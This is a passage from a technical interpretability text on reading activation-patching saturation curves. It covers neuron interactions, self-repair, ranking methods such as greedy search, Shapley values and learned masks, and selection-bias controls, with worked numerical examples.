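| Layer A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Layer B | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| Layer C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The usual reading works for layers A and B. Layer A passes 80% of its final value at *k* = 3 and is nearly flat after that, while layer B takes seven neurons to reach that level and never flattens. Layer C's curve peaks at 1.45 with five neurons, then falls by almost a third. The last three neurons are as harmful alone as they are with the others, so the usual reading, that they interfere with the first five, is wrong here. The curve turns down after *k* = 5 because the next number in the sorted list is the first negative one, and any layer with both helpful and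 harmful neurons will produce such a peak.

If the neurons' effects add, the curve should peak when *k* equals the number of neurons with a positive mean effect. In the decoder's recurrent layer, 94% of effects were positive when patching from speech spoken aloud to mimed speech. If the same share holds for mean effects, the additive prediction would rise until about *k* = 481 of 512, and a much earlier peak would need another explanation.

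Ranking by absolute value would make layer C's curve zigzag: 0.50, 0.90, 1.20, 0.95, 1.15, 1.00, 1.05, 1.00. The effects would be the same, and there would still be no interaction.

Language models contain harmful components of this sort. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently lower performance on a task (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). A researcher who finds half of the helpful components and leaves out all the harmful ones may appear to have recovered the full behaviour or more. In layer C, three of the five helpful neurons give 120% of the whole-layer effect. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. They discuss one proposal, measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full output distributions of the patched and original models. This counts a deviation in either direction as an error, but it also registers changes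 unrelated to the task.

An experiment by Vaidvanathan and colleagues shows how interactions can make the measured effect fall as more components are ablated. They tested GPT-2 Small on a name-completion task for which earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads as mainly responsible. Ablating those 26 heads, by replacing their activations with those from a prompt with unrelated names, lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If the effects added, ablating all 144 would have lowered it by 6.19, but it lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the 26 alone.

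Going from 26 heads to 144 therefore reduces the effect by 1.07, or 23%. The additional heads help the model when the other 26 are intact and push it towards the wrong name when they are not. Because of this interaction, of −2.52, the measured effect in GPT-2 falls even though the additive prediction rises. The same reversal in total effect occurred on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Layer C's curve also falls, by 31% from its peak to its end, but there the late additions have negative effects on their own, so the additive prediction falls too.

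A fall below the additive prediction doesn't identify the mechanism. Later layers may combine the signals in a way that makes them conflict, or the mixed table may disrupt the network because it is unlike anything the network has processed before.

### Averages over different inputs

Layer B's straight line can come from a mechanism that uses only one neuron for each input, even though it suggests that all the neurons contribute equally. Suppose there are eight inputs and eight neurons, and neuron 1 alone carries the whole effect on input 1, neuron 2 alone on input 2, and so on. For each input, patching the matching neuron changes the metric by 1, and patching any other neuron does nothing. Each neuron then has a mean effect of 1/8, or 0.125. Patching the top *k* neurons fully restores *k* of the eight inputs and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average is *k*/8, which is exactly curve B.

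Curve A has the same ambiguity. If neuron 1 alone carries the behaviour on 40% of the inputs, neuron 2 alone on another 30%, neuron 3 alone on another 15%, and so on, the averaged curve is again 0.40, 0.70, 0.85 and the rest. Any set of non-negative effects that sum to 1 can arise in this way. Whatever its shape, the average curve therefore measures how many neurons one fixed list must contain to cover all the inputs, not how many the network uses on a single input.

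To separate the cases, a researcher can rank the neurons and draw a curve separately for each input, then average the curves. If one neuron carries the behaviour on each input, every curve reaches 1 at *k* = 1. If all eight neurons contribute equally to every input, each curve remains a straight line. Per-input rankings are noisier, though, and choosing the largest of many noisy effects exaggerates the start of the curve. Grouping similar inputs, such as all the prompts with the same name, is a compromise that keeps some averaging.

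The decoder experiments give some reason to make this check. Over 200 samples in the recurrent layer, Maghsoudi and Mishra counted between 69 and 129 different winner neurons, depending on the source and target conditions. Picking each winner at random from the 512 neurons would give about 166. Some neurons therefore win more often than chance, but most source-target pairs have no short list of neurons that covers every sample. Noise could also produce many different winners, and the averaged curve has the same shape in either case.

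### Summary numbers

A few numbers make curves easier to compare. The simplest are the values of *k* at which the curve first reaches 50% and 80% of the whole-layer effect. If the curve rises and then falls, the position and height of its peak also matter. The area between the curve and the random-order line uses every point.

The random-order line is the average curve from adding the neurons in random order. Each neuron is in a random set of size *k* with probability *k*/*D*, so if effects add, the expected joint effect is *k*/*D* times the whole-layer effect. The average curve is then a straight line from zero to the curve's end point, even for layer C. If the neurons interact, the random-order curve may bend too, and the researcher has to measure it.

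Dividing *k* by *D* and the effect by its whole-layer value makes both axes run from 0 to 1. With the points joined by straight segments, the area under layer A's curve is 0.78125, which is 0.28125 more than the area of 0.5 under the random-order line.

For additive effects that are all zero or positive, twice this area is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Economists sort people from poorest to richest, plot the share of total income against the share of people, and double the area between that curve and the diagonal. A saturation curve sorts from largest to smallest instead, which rotates the graph by half a turn and leaves the area unchanged. The formula is

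*G* = (2/*D*) × [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(*D*)] / P(*D*) − (*D* + 1)/*D*.

For layer A, the heights sum to 6.75, so *G* = 0.25 × 6.75 − 1.125 = 0.5625. For layer B, *G* is 0. If one of eight neurons carried the whole effect, *G* would be 0.875, the maximum for a layer of that size. The maximum approaches 1 as layers get wider.

| | *k* at 50% | *k* at 80% | Peak | Twice the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
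| Layer A | 2 | 3 | 1.00 at *k* = 8 | 0.5625 |
| Layer B | 4 | 7 | 1.00 at *k* = 8 | 0 |
| Layer C | 1 | 2 | 1.45 at *k* = 5 | 1.15 |

Layer C's values at 50% and 80% are misleading because they make it look more concentrated than layer A. Five of its neurons help, and the whole-layer effect is small only because three others cancel part of what those five do. Twice the area is 1.15, which is outside the possible range of a Gini coefficient, so it can't be interpreted as one. Percentages of the peak are more informative here. Layer C needs two neurons to reach half of its peak and three to reach 80%.

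The problem becomes severe when the whole-layer effect is close to zero. If helpful and harmful neurons almost cancel, a single neuron can reach "500%" of the whole-layer effect, and only the raw heights are then sensible to report. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, similarly treats its recovery score for patching as meaningful only if the denominator is positive and not too small.

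The width of the layer affects the Gini coefficient but not the counts. Adding 56 neurons with no effect to layer A leaves the 80% mark at *k* = 3 but raises *G* from 0.5625 to 0.945. Adding them to layer B raises *G* from 0 to 0.875. This is reasonable for measuring what share of the layer takes part, but it makes a layer of 64 neurons hard to compare with one of 512. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest weighing size against recovery, and consider 80% of performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%. The full curve shows this trade-off in a way that no single number can.

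The peak's position is also sensitive to measurement error. Layer C's curve varies by just 0.05 between *k* = 4 and *k* = 6, so a small error could move its peak by one neuron in either direction. In a wide layer whose curve has a flat top, the peak could move by dozens of neurons.

Some researchers measure only one point on the curve. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026), which concerns the grainy noise in radar images, fixes *k* at 64 neurons in one layer. Restoring the 64 neurons with the largest restoration effects gave a recovery of 44.7%, compared with 29.1% for the 64 ranked highest by sensitivity and between 0.2% and 5.1% for three random sets. The large gap between the ranked and random sets is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters. But a single point can't show whether ten of the 64 would have done nearly as well, or whether the curve was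 still rising steeply at 64.

### Curves relative to k = 1

Both decoder papers plot the change in PCC relative to its value at *k* = 1, which means subtracting the first neuron's effect from every point:

R(*k*) = E(*S*ₖ) − E(*S*₁).

All such curves start at zero when *k* is 1, so the graph doesn't show the size of the largest single-neuron effect, which is the most direct evidence of dominance by one neuron. For layer A, R runs from 0 to 0.60. If the first neuron's effect were 5.00 instead of 0.40, the relative curve would be exactly the same, even though that neuron would supply 89% of the whole-layer effect instead of 40%.

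The true zero, the unpatched network's score, is also missing. If a relative curve rises to 0.1, the patched network may score higher than the unpatched one, or the first patch may have lowered the score by 0.2 and later patches recovered only part of the loss. Without the zero, a reader can't calculate percentages of the whole-layer effect or the area above the random-order line.

Subtracting the first point also removes a useful check. Both decoder sites satisfy the end-point identity, so for the same decoder, source and target, the curves for the 64 convolutional neurons and the 512 recurrent neurons must end at the same height. On relative curves, the end points differ by the difference between the first neurons' effects. That difference may be small in this decoder, since mean single-neuron effects were around 10⁻⁴ and Maghsoudi and colleagues found no neuron that stood out. Reporting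 E(*S*₁) next to the graph would let readers correct for it.

### How a bounded metric bends the curve

The shape of the curve also depends on the scale of the metric. Suppose a model has two possible answers and eight neurons that each add 1 to the logit difference. The curve is a straight line if we plot the logit difference. If we plot the probability of the right answer instead, the curve bends, and its shape depends on the target run's logit difference before patching.

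If the logit difference starts at 0, the probability starts at 0.50 and climbs to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 with the first three neurons, so the other five can add at most 0.05 between them. The curve reaches half its final rise at *k* = 2 and 80% at *k* = 3, the same values as layer A, although all eight neurons contribute equally. The single-neuron effects sum to 1.85, which is more than any probability can change, while the joint effect is only 0.50. A researcher comparing these two figures could conclude that the neurons are largely redundant.

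Starting at −4 gives the opposite result. The probability starts at 0.018, rises to 0.047 with one neuron, reaches 0.50 with four and ends at 0.982. The curve is S-shaped, and its steepening first half looks like evidence of coordination. The eight neurons' separate effects sum to 0.24, but their joint effect is 0.96, about four times as large.

Heimersheim and Nanda find that most patching effects are close to additive in logits, and when metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. Log probability avoids the slow start but still flattens once the right answer is the model's top choice.

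This distortion may have affected a measurement by Zhang and Nanda. They restored groups of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual questions and compared the joint effect with the sum of the layers' separate effects. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the largest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the largest sum. They measured the effects as probabilities, and random noise in the target run had already made the right answer less likely, so the S-shape could account for part of the excess. It probably doesn't account for all of it, since the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak across their combinations of metric, group size and type of corruption. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring several layers together may also stop corrupted information from flowing between them.

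Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide harmful components. In one of Zhang and Nanda's name-completion experiments, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the target run. No patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, and one of two attention heads known to harm performance went undetected.

A saturation curve plotted in probability would show a misleading fall. Suppose a neuron lowers the logit difference by 2. Patching it alone into a run that starts at a logit difference of −5 reduces the probability by 0.006, so the neuron looks irrelevant. Adding it to a set that has already raised the logit difference to 1 reduces the probability by 0.46. The measured curve drops sharply at that point while the additive prediction stays almost flat. This looks like strong interference, even though the neuron's effect in logits is the same in both cases.

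Accuracy bends the curve most because it changes only when the answer flips. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) includes an idealised model in which several components each add a fixed amount to a score, and the decision flips when the score passes zero. In one example, the score starts at −1 and each patch adds 1.5, so any one patch is enough to flip the decision. With eight components, the score curve would be a straight line, but the accuracy curve would jump to its maximum at *k* = 1 and stay there. A researcher looking only at accuracy would credit the entire behaviour to whichever component was patched first.

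The curve can flatten even when later neurons contribute as much to the spectrogram as earlier ones, because PCC cannot exceed 1 and it divides by the spread of the predicted spectrogram, which changes as more neurons are patched. Suppose the true spectrogram is the sum of eight uncorrelated pieces of equal variance, and each neuron supplies one piece. With only *k* pieces in place, PCC is √(*k*/8). The first neuron brings it to 0.35 and the second to 0.50, while the eighth adds only 0.06.

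Only a linear layer follows the decoder's recurrent layer, so the changes that the patched neurons make to the predicted spectrogram add exactly. Any difference between the measured curve and the additive prediction for the recurrent layer must therefore come from how PCC scores the combined spectrogram.

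## When single effects do not predict joint effects

Ranking neurons by their separate effects works well when those effects add. When they don't, the neurons that matter most can end up far down the list, and the curve then suggests a broad mechanism where a narrow one exists. How far the ranking can go wrong depends on the interactions. For two neurons *i* and *j*, the pairwise interaction is

I(*i*, *j*) = E({*i*, *j*}) − E({*i*}) − E({*j*}).

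A positive interaction means that the pair's effect is larger than the sum of its members' separate effects, and a negative one means that it is smaller. Three or more neurons can have a large interaction even when no two of them interact. Suppose patching three neurons together raises the metric by 1, but patching only one or two of them does nothing. Every pairwise interaction is then 0, while the interaction of the three is 1.

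### Two neurons that act only together

If only two neurons in a layer of *D* matter, and patching both raises the metric by 1 while patching either one alone does nothing, then all *D* single-neuron effects are 0. The ranking then depends only on rounding errors and measurement noise. The saturation curve stays at 0 until the patched set includes both neurons, then jumps to 1.

In a random order, the two neurons divide the rest of the list into three parts of equal average length. The jump therefore comes on average at

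*k* = 2(*D* + 1)/3,

which is 6 in a layer of 8 neurons and 342 in a layer of 512. For *r* neurons that act only together, the average is *r*(*D* + 1)/(*r* + 1), or 466 of 512 for a group of ten. The position is even worse if the other neurons have small positive effects, because a signed ranking puts all of those first. If 90% of a 512-neuron layer has such effects, the pair comes after about 460 other neurons.

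On a single input, the jump makes the pair easy to find. One member is the neuron whose addition causes the jump, and the other is among the neurons added earlier. A researcher can patch the known member together with half of the earlier neurons, keep whichever half restores the effect, and repeat until one candidate remains. With 341 candidates, this takes about nine passes.

Averaging over inputs can smooth the jump away. Suppose that each input depends on a different, randomly placed pair of neurons. The average curve then follows the probability that the top-k set contains both members of a pair, which is *k*(*k* − 1)/(*D*(*D* − 1)). In a layer of 512 neurons, it reaches half its final height only at about *k* = 362. Each input needs just two neurons, but a reader might conclude from the curve that the behaviour depends on activity across the whole layer. The curve differs from that of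 a layer with many small independent effects because it keeps getting steeper and the additive prediction stays at zero. Plotting the prediction can therefore show that neurons are coordinated, but it doesn't identify which ones.

### Two neurons that back each other up

Redundant neurons produce the opposite error, in which adding the single effects overestimates the joint effect. In the toy network that outputs the larger of its two neurons' values, patching in either neuron alone has the full effect of 1. Patching in both also gives 1, so the interaction is −1. The curve saturates at *k* = 1, while the additive prediction rises to 2 at *k* = 2. Ablating either neuron alone has no effect, so the ablation curve looks just like the patching curve of a pair that acts only together.

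The table shows how much the output changes in three two-neuron networks. "Patching in" copies good values into the bad run, and "ablating" copies bad values into the good run.

| Output of the network | Intervention | Each neuron alone | Both neurons | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of the two values | Patching in | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Smaller of the two values | Ablating | 1 | 1 | −1 |
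| Larger of the two values | Patching in | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Larger of the two values | Ablating | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Average of the two values | Either | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these arrangements AND, OR and ADDER gates. According to the paper, standard methods for finding the components behind a behaviour often detect only part of an OR gate, but combining the two interventions can identify and distinguish all three types. In the table, measuring each neuron alone in both directions distinguishes all three networks from one another and from inert neurons, without patching any pairs. This takes only twice as many passes as an ordinary ranking.

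Single-neuron patching and ablation can both miss a group of neurons that matters jointly. Suppose the output needs either *a* and *b* together or *c* and *d* together. Patching in any one of the four neurons has no effect because its partner is missing, and ablating any one has no effect because the other pair still works.

### Interactions inside a single effect

Even the effect of one component depends on the state of the others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the drop in score from ablating a component in the good run equals the gain from patching it into the bad run plus an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. In the earlier example of a transformer layer, patching raised the score by 2 and ablating lowered it by 3, so the interaction was 1. Researchers usually treat the drop as the component's own contribution, but it also includes the interaction.

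The interaction between a component and the rest of the network is zero if later layers respond linearly or if the change of prompt leaves the rest of the network unaffected. Otherwise, it depends on how much the component changes, how much the rest of the network changes, and how nonlinear the later computation is between the two states. A neuron's effect and its interaction both shrink roughly in proportion to the size of the change, so the interaction can be as large a share of a single neuron's effect as of a whole attention head's. Interactions can also occur without a residual stream, because a patched neuron always acts together with the other neurons in its layer.

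Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models in both directions. When the two prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the rankings for GPT-2 Small were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. For name completion, with unrelated names in the second prompt, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

Patching in one GPT-2 Small head that copies the right name to the output raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head, but ablating it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. For a head that helps detect repeated names, patching had an effect of only 0.020, while ablation had an effect of 1.082. Patching in this head alone does little because the prompts with unrelated names contain no repeated name for it to detect.

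A researcher who ranks neurons by ablation and then draws the curve by patching them in may therefore put them in a poor order. The same problem can arise when the ranking uses patching and the curve uses ablation.

Ablating components together involves interactions between them that single ablations do not measure. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Ablating one early MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 24% more than the sum, because their functions partly overlap.

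### Self-repair

Later layers may also compensate for damage to earlier ones. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would give a network an obvious reason to develop backups.

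Self-repair can appear even without backup components. Suppose that an attention head adds 5 to the logit difference and that later neurons always cancel 60% of what it adds, for a net contribution of 2. Ablating the head removes both the 5 and the −3, so the output falls by only 2. The later neurons appear to have repaired a loss of 3, but they just had nothing left to cancel. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that a sparse set of MLP neurons cancels output in this way. It measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text in several models, and found it widespread but imperfect and noisy.

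Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that counterweights like this explain self-repair in general. They varied the strength λ of an intervention and measured the response of units further downstream. In their account, the response of a unit *r* follows a straight line,

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is a constant and the slope γ_r is already present before any ablation. On one task, which asks for verdicts on facts, 68 of 81 downstream directions in four models followed this law.

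Linear compensation makes single effects smaller without making them interact. If later neurons cancel 60% of what each of two heads adds, the effect of ablating both heads is still exactly the sum of their separate effects, as the additive prediction says. Effects do interact when a backup component becomes important only once the main components are missing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 Small. The effect of ablating one head grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after they ablated the three heads that normally copy the name, which purely linear compensation would not produce. Earlier researchers had described four heads as close substitutes for those three, but the effects of three of the four barely changed, with interactions of at most 0.02.

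*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backup components by ablating a given primary set, measuring the remaining components again, and looking for those whose effects have grown. Given one member of a redundant pair, this method would find the other. However, it requires a primary set, and ordinary single-component rankings may not identify the right one.

Self-repair depends on the layers after the patched one. Patching the recurrent layer of the brain-to-speech decoder can't trigger it, because only a linear layer follows.

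### Every subset of twelve neurons

When there are only a few neurons, a researcher can measure every combination instead of inferring interactions from a curve. Yavuz did this for his groups of twelve. His results on two-fact questions, such as the one about The Lion King, show how many of the neurons it takes to change an answer.

He wrote 20 of these questions and tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on them. The models got nearly all the separate facts right but only about half of the combined questions. He kept the questions that a model got right with a logit difference of at least 1, which left 11 each for Qwen and Llama and 10 for Gemma. He counted an answer as flipped if patching from the run on the first part of the question made the model favour the intermediate answer (Simba) over the correct one (Scar).

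Patching all twelve neurons together flipped 10 of 11 answers in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. When the models wrote out their answers, 9 in Qwen, 9 in Llama and 8 in Gemma began with the intermediate name. The patches raised the logit of the intermediate answer (e.g. Simba) by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer (e.g. Scar) by 3.7. Patching twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer.

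The full group was rarely necessary. Across the questions that flipped, the smallest sufficient subset had between one and eight neurons:

| Model | Questions that flipped | Smallest sufficient subset | Median | Questions with two disjoint sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 4 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 2 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 2 | 7 |

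On the Lion King question, the smallest subsets had 4, 8 and 7 neurons. In 8 of the 28 cases, one neuron was enough.

Disjoint sufficient subsets (those with no neurons in common) can arise without any interaction, so they do not by themselves establish backup. Suppose that twelve neurons each shift the logit difference by 1. If the model prefers the right answer by 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three disjoint sufficient subsets. At 7.5, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the original logit difference was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was higher. He chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data.

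Only 4 of 726 pairs in Qwen, 7 of 726 in Llama and 11 of 660 in Gemma had a clearly measurable interaction. Many smaller interactions could still explain why joint effects were typically about 20% below the sum of the single effects. If twelve single effects sum to 10 logits and the joint effect is 8, the missing 2 logits average about 0.03 for each of the 66 pairs. Yavuz could not detect interactions that small. Low numerical precision produced errors of up to 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model, and he counted an interaction only if it exceeded both three times that error and 5% of the full effect.

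The groups were specific to their questions. When Yavuz rephrased a question, the effects of the 4,095 non-empty subsets kept almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On a different question, copying activations from that question's own first part into the same neurons removed only 9% to 18% of the model's preference for the right answer, compared with 152% to 189% on the original question. The effect on the original question was partly simple disruption, though, because copying in activations from an unrelated two-fact question still removed 85% to 92% of the preference.

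These pilot results come from small models and at most 11 questions per model, with patches only at the final token. They also provide little evidence about neurons that act only together because, as Yavuz acknowledges, choosing candidates by their single effects may miss purely joint effects.

### Other ways to choose the set

Measuring every pair is the most direct way to find neurons that have an effect only together. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, so this takes 26 million passes for 200 samples, compared with 102,400 for a ranking by single effects. A GPT-2 XL layer has 20 million pairs, so it needs 20 million passes for a single prompt. Measuring pairs also misses any group of three neurons that has an effect only when all three are combined, and 512 neurons form 22 million groups of three.

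Greedy selection measures the remaining neurons again after each addition and adds the one that helps most. *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020) uses it to build small networks from large ones, starting with no neurons and repeatedly adding the one that most reduces the error. *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021) uses it to approximate the best subset, which would be too hard to find exactly. That version can pick the same neuron several times, which gives that neuron more weight in an average. Patching a neuron a second time changes nothing, so a greedy saturation curve uses each neuron once.

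Ordering all 512 neurons greedily takes 512 + 511 + … + 1 = 131,328 passes per input. Stopping after ten neurons takes 5,075. Greedy selection handles a redundant pair well. Once one member is in the set, the other adds nothing and ranks low, although the ranking then doesn't show that it is a backup. Greedy selection does less well with a pair that acts only together, because neither member helps at first. It adds neurons arbitrarily until it picks one of the two, on average at *k* = 171, and then adds the partner immediately, so the jump comes at *k* = 172 on average instead of 342. If other neurons have small positive effects, greedy selection adds those first and may stop before it reaches the pair.

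Estimates can reduce the computation needed for repeated measurements. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) selects biological neurons that predict another neuron's activity, for instance among 1,485 cells recorded in a mouse's hippocampus. Exact greedy selection requires a separate model fit for every candidate at every step. The paper approximates each candidate's benefit instead, so it needs only one fit per step. The equivalent for patching is to recompute the gradients after adding each neuron, so that one backward pass updates the estimates for the whole layer.

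*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two interventions interact. A network receives *x*, copies it, and multiplies the two copies. Adding δ₁ to *x* before the copying and δ₂ to one copy afterwards produces an interaction of δ₁δ₂. With *x* = 3, δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 2, the separate effects are 7 and 6, but the joint effect is 15, which is 2 more than their sum. The gradient with respect to *x* is originally 6 and rises to 8 once δ₂ is added. Multiplying that increase of 2 by δ₁ gives the interaction.

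#### Shapley values

A Shapley value averages a neuron's contribution over all the orders in which a researcher could add the neurons:

φᵢ = average over orders of [E(neurons before *i*, and *i*) − E(neurons before *i*)].

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to image networks. They prove that if a set of *r* neurons produces an effect of 1 only when all of them are present, each member gets a value of 1/*r* and every other neuron gets 0. Two neurons that act only together therefore get 0.5 each and rank at the top, so the curve jumps at *k* = 2.

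Two neurons each get a Shapley value of 0.5 if they act only together, if they are redundant, or if they are independent with an effect of 0.5 each. Shapley values alone can't distinguish these cases, but a saturation curve in Shapley order can. At *k* = 1, the curve is at 0 for the neurons that act only together, 1 for the redundant ones and 0.5 for the independent ones.

The exact calculation requires testing every subset of neurons, so researchers average each neuron's effect over random orders. With 512 neurons, 100 orders take 51,200 passes per input and give a standard error of 0.05 for a value of 0.5. For the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, Ghorbani and Zou needed about 45 million passes, each on 128 images, which took 21 hours on 100 machines. They removed filters from the full network in random order and stopped once accuracy fell below a threshold, usually after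 fewer than 1,500 removals.

This shortcut limits what the estimates can detect. When two filters back each other up, an effect appears only once both are gone, and both are among the first 1,500 filters removed in less than 1% of orders. If the network needs both filters, removing either one is enough to show an effect, and this happens within 1,500 removals in about 17% of orders. The estimates will therefore detect joint necessity more readily than backup.

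The Shapley values were still useful in practice. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. For four selected image classes, removing filters with high Shapley values also did more damage than removing filters chosen by ablating each one separately, which suggests that the single effects had missed interactions.

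#### Learned masks

An optimiser can also search for the whole set at once. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) gives each neuron *i* a mask value *m*ᵢ and computes

new activation = (1 − *m*ᵢ) × old activation + *m*ᵢ × replacement value.

A mask value of 0 leaves the neuron unchanged, and 1 replaces it completely. Training adjusts the mask to produce the desired change while altering only a small share of the neurons, such as 1% to 5%.

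Whether gradient-based optimisation finds a pair of neurons that act only together depends on the starting point. Suppose the effect is the product *m*₁*m*₂, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the neurons' mask values. The gradient for each value is then the other value. If both start at 0, both gradients are 0 and neither value changes. If both start at 0.5, each has a gradient of 0.5, and the optimiser will increase them unless the penalty for using more neurons is stronger. If the two neurons are redundant, such a penalty favours keeping just one, and different runs may keep different ones.

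Ernst and colleagues start from the neurons with the largest estimated effects, then repeatedly adjust the set and the strength of each change. They take up to 50 steps and repeat the search ten times, randomly varying the starting values. This variation means that neurons with no initial gradient can enter the set. Their neurons are coordinates of attention-head outputs rather than MLP activations. On 12 tasks in three models, changing 64 neurons this way gave average accuracies of 0.86 to 0.98, compared with 0.53 to 0.74 for 64 neurons chosen by a single round of estimates.

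Many of the neurons chosen by the search were not in the original top 64, so re-estimation changed the set. But the difference in accuracy may overstate the benefit of choosing better neurons, because the search also tuned a separate strength for each neuron, while the simpler method used one common factor for all of them.

The table compares these methods on the 512-neuron layer in which only two neurons matter, and only together. The comparison assumes a single input and no measurement noise.

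| Method | Cost | Jump in the curve | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single effects, patching in | 512 passes | *k* = 342 on average | Neurons that act only together |
| Single effects, both directions | 1,024 passes | *k* = 2 | Joint groups that back each other up |
| Every pair | 130,816 passes | *k* = 2 | Larger groups that act only as a whole |
| Greedy selection | 131,328 passes | *k* = 172 on average | The first member of a joint group |
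| Shapley values, 100 orders | 51,200 passes | *k* = 2 | The type of interaction |
| Learned mask, with the settings of Ernst and colleagues | Up to 500 steps, each of one or more passes | *k* = 2 if the search finds the pair | Backups, and pairs with no gradient at the start |

Any of these methods can rank the neurons for a saturation curve. If a greedy or Shapley curve rises well above the single-effect curve at the same *k*, the usual ranking by single effects has missed a better set of neurons. The comparison needs inputs held out from selection, because a method that tries more sets is more likely to find one that scores well through noise alone.

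## Controls for selection, disruption and content

Ranking neurons by their single effects is also a form of selection, and it can produce a rising curve from noise alone. Patching is deterministic for a given network and input, but a neuron's effect varies between inputs, so its mean over a limited sample depends partly on which inputs were sampled. If the effect has a standard deviation of *s* between inputs, its mean over *N* inputs has a random error with standard deviation σ = *s*/√*N*.

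### Selection on noise

Suppose that none of a layer's 512 neurons has a true effect, and that the errors in their measured means are independent and normally distributed. About half of the means will be positive by chance, and the ranking puts those first. If effects add and the researcher draws the curve on the same inputs, its height at *k* is the sum of the *k* largest errors. It peaks near *k* = 256 at about

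512σ/√(2π) ≈ 204σ,

and then the negative errors bring it back to around zero. If σ were 10⁻⁴, the size of the mean effects in the brain-to-speech decoder, the false peak would be about 0.02 on the PCC scale. Maghsoudi and Mishra rank neurons by their mean effect across the dataset, so the size of σ matters for reading their curves.

Comparing the measured curve with the additive prediction doesn't reveal the problem here, because the joint effect on every input is the sum of the single effects, so the curve lies exactly on the prediction. Comparing the top neurons with random ones on the same inputs doesn't reveal it either. The top 12 errors add up to about 28σ, while the total for 12 random neurons has a standard deviation of only 3.5σ, so the selected set looks extraordinary.

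Noise also makes distributed effects look concentrated. If every neuron has the same true effect, σ, the true curve is a straight line that ends at 512σ, but the ranking adds the same bulge as before. At *k* = 256 the measured curve reaches 256σ + 204σ = 460σ, so half of the neurons appear to supply 90% of the effect.

This error is known as the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on the design of experiments, describes it as the tendency to overestimate effects that were chosen for being large. In the simulations of *Valuing Winners* (2026), the bias was largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties between the options. When all the neurons in a layer contribute about equally, hundreds of options are nearly tied, so the bias is worst in the layers where it would be most misleading for a few neurons to appear dominant.

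### Held-out rankings

The remedy is to rank the neurons on one half of the inputs and draw the curve on the other half. In the layer without true effects, the errors in the two halves are unrelated, so the expected curve is flat at zero. An actual curve will still vary around zero. Each mean now uses half as many inputs, which raises its standard error to √2σ, and at *k* = 256 the curve has a standard deviation of about 23σ. This variation is far smaller than the false peak of 204σ, but it may look like a gentle rise or fall.

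Splitting the data has a cost when some effects are real. Suppose that the neurons' true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation equal to σ. The expected height at *k* = 256 then depends on how the researcher uses the inputs:

| Inputs used for ranking | Inputs used for the curve | Expected height at *k* = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (true order known) | Any | 204σ |
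| All | The same inputs | 289σ |
| All | New inputs | 144σ |
| Half | The other half | 118σ |
| Four fifths | The remaining fifth | 136σ |

Ranking the neurons and measuring the curve on the same inputs overstates the best possible result by 41%. A held-out curve fairly estimates what its ranking achieves, but it underestimates what the best *k* neurons could do because a noisy ranking puts some neurons in the wrong place.

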